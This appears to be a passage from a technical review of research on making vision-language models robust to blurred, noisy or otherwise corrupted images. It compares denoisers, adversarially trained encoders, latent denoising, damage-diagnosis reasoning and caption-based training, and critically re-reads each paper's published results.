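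Priors don't fully explain how the language model handles a poor image. On the Pascal VOC questions, a text-only model scored 8.7%, so the LLaVA models' 87% on corrupted photographs must come almost entirely from the image. The language model can even compensate for a weak encoder. When Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) restricted self-attention in three CLIP-based models, leaving the visual features with less context, the language model could largely recover the lost performance (*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*).

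Adversarial images may cause errors in a different way. *Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that successful and failed attacks disturbed the encoder's output by similar amounts, and that the language model then amplified or suppressed the change. This evidence is correlational.

### Which errors are being explained

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies count different errors. Veikherman and colleagues studied mistakes on ordinary photographs, while Piórczyński and colleagues studied the additional mistakes that corruption causes. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong on clean images, 24 of them despite having the visual evidence needed to answer. Blur then causes 12 more errors by destroying such evidence. The language model accounts for 24 of the 42 total errors (57%), but none of the 12 that blur added.

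The evidence points mainly to the encoder as the source of the errors that severe corruption adds, because detail that was still recoverable from the pixels often didn't reach the language model in usable form. The language model probably contributes too, since the document parser WeVisDoc improved on recaptured pages after training that left its encoder unchanged.

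## Training models to withstand degraded images

If an encoder loses detail that could still be recovered from the pixels, further training might teach a model to keep more of it. Researchers have tried cleaning the image before it reaches the encoder, retraining the encoder, teaching the language model to repair visual tokens or reason about the damage, and changing the training examples.

Training that improves a model's general accuracy usually raises its score on corrupted images too, so a fair test of a new robustness method needs a baseline trained the same way without that method.

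### Cleaning the image first

A denoiser is a network trained to turn a corrupted image back into the clean original. *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* (2026) trained a separate denoiser for each corruption, on images resized to 224 × 224 pixels. The brightness and saturation denoisers each took nearly six hours to train.

These denoisers were trained to minimise the mean squared error between their output and the clean pixels, so they tend to blur uncertain details rather than invent them. If a smudged pixel was equally likely to have been black (0) or white (255), the output with the lowest expected error is grey (127.5). A restoration network trained to produce realistic pictures instead picks one plausible version. It may turn a smudged 6 into a crisp 0, with no indication to the language model that the digit was a guess.

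In *Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters*, Li, Xiao and colleagues object that restoration networks optimise a pixel-level score. Such a score gives a patch of wall the same weight as a patch of small print, although the answer may depend only on the print. Shrinking a large document to 224 pixels would also remove the print before denoising.

Cleaning images can still help, as Restormer did in Bhutani and colleagues' tests on noisy images. But in one set of tasks, Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues' restoration network made a robot policy less successful on clean images, so a system that cleans its images also needs a reliable way to recognise which ones don't need cleaning.

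### Matching corrupted images to their clean copies

Researchers can train the encoder to give a corrupted image the same vector as its clean original, instead of repairing the pixels. *Photo-Realistic Image Restoration in the Wild with Controlled Vision-Language Models* (2024) trained a CLIP encoder on damaged images to match the vectors that a frozen CLIP encoder produced for the clean originals. The loss was based on the absolute differences between the two vectors. If noise moves an image vector from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.28, 0.96), those differences add up to 0.32 + 0.16 = 0.48, and training pushes the sum towards zero. The paper used the trained encoder's vectors to guide image restoration, so it doesn't show whether a model that answers questions would benefit.

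Li, Xiao and colleagues propose adding small trainable modules, called adapters, to an existing model instead of restoring the images. Matching corrupted features to clean ones may bring only limited gains on its own. When Piórczyński and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of clean and corrupted visual tokens, it recovered at most a quarter of the lost accuracy. But that network worked on the encoder's output, and retraining the encoder itself could recover detail that never reaches the output.

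*Machine Vision Therapy* (2023) uses a multimodal language model to correct the labels that CLIP assigns to images, then trains CLIP on the corrected labels. The method does not require clean copies of the images. Over six kinds of noise and blur, it raised CLIP's average accuracy by 2.9 points, from 52.5%. The corrections gave about 2 of those points without retraining CLIP. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, accuracy rose from 30.6% to 33.5%, so most of the accuracy lost to the noise was not recovered.

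### Encoders trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training computes the small pixel change that most harms the model's performance, applies it to the image and trains the model on the result. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested whether an encoder trained this way also withstands ordinary noise and blur. They put several encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and trained each version with the standard LLaVA recipe.

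Among the hardened encoders, FARE is a version of CLIP fine-tuned to keep an attacked image's vector close to the original one, whereas AdvXLCLIP-L learned from attacked images throughout its pretraining on web images and captions. Malik and colleagues measured the relative drop in score between severity 1 and severity 5 of the ImageNet-C corruptions. The table gives the average drop over all 15 corruptions, then the drops for three of them.

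| Test | Standard CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions), clean accuracy | 75.5% | 67.1% | 72.4% |
| Captions, average drop | 24% | 52% | 36% |
| VQAv2, average drop | 13% | 18% | 14% |
| OK-VQA (questions needing outside knowledge), average drop | 13% | 19% | 13% |
| VQAv2, reduced contrast | 13% | 31% | 37% |
| VQAv2, Gaussian noise | 19% | 24% | 15% |
| VQAv2, JPEG compression | 10% | 2% | −1% |

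On average, AdvXLCLIP-L withstands corruption better than earlier hardened encoders such as FARE, as Malik and colleagues conclude, but standard CLIP did as well as or better than both. Standard CLIP also had the highest VQAv2 score on clean images. Reduced contrast did the most damage, lowering AdvXLCLIP-L's caption score by 95%, compared with 31% for standard CLIP. Fog had a similar though smaller effect.

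The size of the training attacks may explain this pattern. FARE's attacks changed each pixel by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale, which can spread fine, irregular patterns over the image. JPEG artefacts and noise resemble these patterns more than fog does, because fog shifts whole regions by much larger amounts.

The drop measure leaves out the accuracy a model loses between the clean image and severity 1. A model that fell from 70% on clean images to 50% at severity 1 and then to 45% at severity 5 would have a drop of only 10%. Models with small JPEG drops could therefore have lost more accuracy at severity 1.

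Adversarial training did improve accuracy under attack, as intended. Under the strongest attack, average accuracy on four question sets was 0% with standard CLIP, 14% with FARE and 26% with AdvXLCLIP-L. It is a reasonable choice for systems likely to be attacked, but these results give little reason to use it for poor photographs.

### Repairing visual tokens inside the language model

Latent denoising damages visual tokens during training and makes the language model reconstruct what was lost. An early relative appeared in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (2020), which added random noise to image vectors but trained the model only to give the right answer. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* adds a direct reconstruction task, which works as follows:

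1. The frozen encoder and the projector turn a clean training image into visual tokens.
2. The method adds random noise to about 10% of the tokens, mostly those for prominent parts of the image. It replaces another 2%, mostly from less prominent parts, with a learned "mask" vector. For an image with 576 tokens, that means about 58 noisy tokens and 12 masked ones.
3. The language model processes the damaged sequence together with the text.
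4. Halfway through the language model, a small decoder tries to predict the encoder's original vector for each damaged patch.
5. Training combines the usual loss on the written answer with losses on these predictions.

The noise is mild. Each noisy token becomes

noisy token = (1 − τ) × original token + τ × random noise

with τ drawn between 0 and 0.15. If an entry in the token is 2, τ is 0.1 and the random draw is −1, the entry becomes 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7. Prominent patches get noise instead of masks because the language model reads tokens in order, so it can't use later patches to fill in an important one that is missing.

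Training uses three losses on the predictions. The first brings each prediction close to the original vector, and the second preserves the similarities between patches of the same image. The third makes each prediction match its own patch better than it matches other patches, so the decoder can't do well by predicting the same average vector for every patch. Developers discard the decoder after training, so the model runs at its original speed.

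The paper compared each model with a baseline trained on the same data without denoising. It then corrupted the test images at severity 5 with noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. These are averages over ten benchmarks, with the baseline first in each cell:

| Model | Clean images | Severity 5 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP | 52.4 / 53.3 | 46.3 / 48.6 | 6.1 / 4.7 |
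| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9 / 77.7 | 56.0 / 59.0 | 19.9 / 18.7 |

Denoising improved scores on both clean and corrupted images, with a larger gain on the corrupted ones. With denoising, corruption lowered LLaVA's scores by about a quarter less than before, but Qwen's by only about 6% less. Training didn't include corrupted pixels, so the gain doesn't come from exposure to the test corruptions.

Latent denoising did little for severely damaged text. Noise lowered Qwen's score on TextVQA from 81.8 to 34.1, and the denoising version scored 36.5. Results on MMStar, a multiple-choice set designed to require the image, are weak evidence for denoising. The paper points out that LLaVA with denoising scored higher on noisy images (35.3) than the baseline did on clean ones (33.7), but the lead is only 1.6 points and random guessing would score about 25. The denoising model's score on MMMU rose from 36.2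 on clean images to 37.3 on noisy ones, probably by chance rather than because noise helped.

Scores improved in all 88 comparisons at severity 5 for these two models. This is good evidence that the trained models are better than their baselines, but the comparisons aren't independent tests of the method, because they all use the same two pairs of models. Further training runs would show how much the gain varies.

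The encoder stayed frozen, so the improvement must come from better use of its output. In LLaVA, the visual vectors in the middle of the language model also became easier to classify, by up to 3.8 points in a test on ImageNet photographs. The language model therefore contributes to the performance lost to corruption, as the WeVisDoc results had suggested for documents, although repairing its part recovered only a modest share of that performance.

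### Naming the damage before answering

In *Robust-R1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write down what was wrong with an image before answering a question about it. They damaged 11,000 images from an existing question set, using 16 kinds of simulated damage such as motion blur, a dirty lens, compression and watermarks, and kept 1,000 for validation.

Each training example lists the types of damage in the image, the strength of each from 0 to 1, and how each affects the picture. It then contains reasoning about the scene as if the image were undamaged, followed by the answer. GPT-4o wrote these explanations with access to the correct answer and, in some steps, the clean image. A quarter of the training data was used to teach the model this format through ordinary fine-tuning, and the rest was used for reinforcement learning with two rewards.

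The diagnosis reward is 1 minus the error in strength if the model names the right type of damage, and −1 if it names the wrong one. If an image has blur of strength 0.7, answering "blur, 0.5" earns 0.8. The length reward is

length reward = 1 − |actual length − target length| ÷ target length

Targets are longer for worse damage. With a target of 200 tokens, a reply of 250 earns 0.75.

As printed, the diagnosis formula can score a perfect diagnosis lower than no diagnosis when an image has several kinds of damage. It compares every named type with every true type, adds 1 for each match and subtracts 1 for each mismatch. On an image with blur, noise and a watermark, a perfect diagnosis has three matches and six mismatches, for a total of −3, while naming nothing scores 0. The software may avoid this problem by pairing the types differently.

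Tang and colleagues tested several versions on R-Bench, whose answers and captions they scored from 0 to 100:

| Version | Multiple choice, severe damage | Captions, severe damage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.3 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Fine-tuned with reasoning | 56.1 | 35.2 | 48.9 |
| Full Robust-R1 | 61.0 | 34.8 | 50.2 |
| Robust-R1 without diagnosis reward | 55.1 | 32.5 | 48.8 |
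| Robust-R1 without length reward | 59.8 | 31.9 | 49.1 |

The overall gain is 1.7 points. The 3.7-point gain on multiple-choice questions with severely degraded images probably represents only about six more correct answers, since most of the scores in that column are consistent with a set of 164 questions.

Removing the diagnosis reward lowered the overall score by 1.4 points, even though neither reward checks whether the answer is right. This is some evidence that learning to recognise damage can help a model answer despite it, which comparisons between existing models couldn't establish. The effect is small, so confirming it would require repeated training runs.

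Tang and colleagues also damaged the images in three other benchmarks and report that their model's scores fell markedly less than those of all the baselines, but their figures don't support this. Each table cell gives the original Qwen model's result first and Robust-R1's second.

| Benchmark | Clean | Strongest damage | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMB (questions in several languages) | 80.6 / 81.4 | 74.5 / 75.3 | 6.1 / 6.1 |
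| MMStar | 54.7 / 56.9 | 48.7 / 49.5 | 6.1 / 7.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 65.2 / 67.7 | 60.6 / 63.3 | 4.6 / 4.4 |

Robust-R1 was more accurate than the original model in every condition, but damaged images lowered its accuracy by about as much, and by slightly more on MMStar. Gemma 3 4B lost less accuracy than either on all three benchmarks, though it started from lower scores. The version with fine-tuning alone scored 63.9 on damaged RealWorldQA images, slightly better than the full method. The tests seem to use the same kinds of damage as the training, which should have favoured Robust-R1.

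Latent denoising and Robust-R1 were both tested on corrupted MMStar images, but with different models and different corruptions, so their scores don't show which method is better.

The training may also teach the model to confidently reconstruct what it can't see, because every example ends with the correct answer, even when the damage has hidden the evidence for it. Adding examples in which the right response is to decline to answer, as TIDE does for black and wrong images, might reduce that risk.

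### Changing the training examples

The simplest remedy is data augmentation, which adds corrupted copies of images to the training set with their original answers. Tang and colleagues tested something close to this by fine-tuning Qwen on their damaged images without the reasoning. Its overall R-Bench score fell from 48.5 to 44.7. On multiple-choice questions, the score rose slightly under mild damage, from 64.1 to 65.9, but fell from 57.3 to 47.6 under severe damage.

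They conclude that explicit reasoning is essential. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the answer-only version also lacked reinforcement learning, and training on short answers may have harmed its captions, which lost between 6 and 10 points. Still, it shows that adding damaged images to the training data can make a model worse. Augmentation can also be too specific. A conventional classifier trained on blur gained little or no protection against noise, and vice versa.

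NoisyRollout, a reinforcement-learning method from 2025, has the model attempt each question several times with the clean image and several times with a moderately distorted copy, then learn from all the attempts together. The distortion becomes weaker as training goes on. It is mainly meant to make the attempts more varied so that the model discovers better ways to reason. Higher scores on ordinary benchmarks would show that this worked, but not that the model had become robust to noise.

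Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, left the images alone and added text. They divide the information that an image and a question give about an answer into four parts:

total = shared + image only + text only + available only from both together

Ryan and colleagues expected that training a model on examples whose image and text share information would teach it to use both sources and to rely on one when the other is damaged. For example, if the question is "Is this edible?" and the photograph shows noodles, the useful information is mostly in the image. Adding the caption "a bowl of noodles" to the question puts some of it in the text too.

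Their measurements only partly confirm that captions increase shared information. On the test portion of a set of hateful memes, captions from a large model raised the estimate by 88%, compared with 31% for random text. On the validation portion, captions from a small model raised it by 40%, compared with 42% for random text. Because random text also raises the estimate, it is a poor guide to how much the captions contributed.

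For the main test, they trained five models on about 984,000 examples, adding captions to none, a quarter or half of them. They then added three kinds of noise to images from GQA. The training had not used noisy images. These are the clean accuracies and the approximate accuracies at severity 5, worked out from the published relative changes:

| Model | No captions | Captions on 25% | Captions on 50% |
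|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM 256M | 29.8 → 26.8 | 31.7 → 29.8 | 31.1 → 28.9 |
| SmolVLM 500M | 31.7 → 28.2 | 31.3 → 28.2 | 28.9 → 25.7 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 39.7 → 35.8 | 39.6 → 35.2 | 39.7 → 36.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 4B | 33.3 → 33.1 | 28.6 → 31.2 | 35.8 → 35.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 37.2 → 35.2 | 37.7 → 36.1 | 38.3 → 36.3 |

Training with captions on half the examples gave the best or second-best result at severity 5 for four of the five models, and the worst for the fifth. A relative measure of robustness can be misleading, as with the 4B model trained with captions on a quarter of its examples. Its accuracy rose by 9% under severe noise, which counts as excellent stability, but its clean accuracy had fallen by almost 5 points, and it scored below the model trained without captions both on clean images and under severe noise.

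The test questions came without captions, so any benefit must come from what the captions taught the model about images in general. Other scores varied erratically. The 8B model scored 43.0 on TextVQA without captions, 27.2 with a quarter and 42.6 with half, which suggests that differences between training runs may be larger than many of the effects on noisy images.

Ryan and colleagues' headline result, a 38.3% reduction in visually induced errors, comes from a different test, in which the images are ambiguous or altered to mislead. For the largest SmolVLM, these errors fell from 349 to 156, but errors that the benchmark attributes to both image and text rose from 275 to 404. Total errors fell by about 8%, from 688 to 631.

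### Photographs that were poor when taken

Most of these tests add damage in software. VizWiz consists of photographs taken by blind people and their questions about them, so its blur, bad framing and poor light are real. Latent denoising raised its three models' scores by 0.8, 3.4 and 2.0 points on VizWiz, and by 0.6, 2.3 and 1.2 points on VQAv2, which uses ordinary photographs. The method therefore helps with real photographs of poor quality, but only slightly more than with good ones, and the questions in the two sets also differ.

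In Malik and colleagues' tests, FARE scored 43.7% on VizWiz and standard CLIP scored 43.6%, although FARE was 8 points behind on VQAv2. The similar VizWiz scores don't establish that FARE works as well as CLIP on those images. Some VizWiz photographs don't contain the answer, and a model gets credit for responding that the question is unanswerable, which may partly make up for a weaker encoder. The test also used only 500 images, so it could have missed a real difference of a few points.

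A more direct test would compare a model trained on degraded images with one trained equally but without them, using the same questions about good and bad photographs of the same scenes. PureDocBench's results for document parsers trained on damaged pages come closest to this, but they don't show how much the damaged examples themselves contributed.
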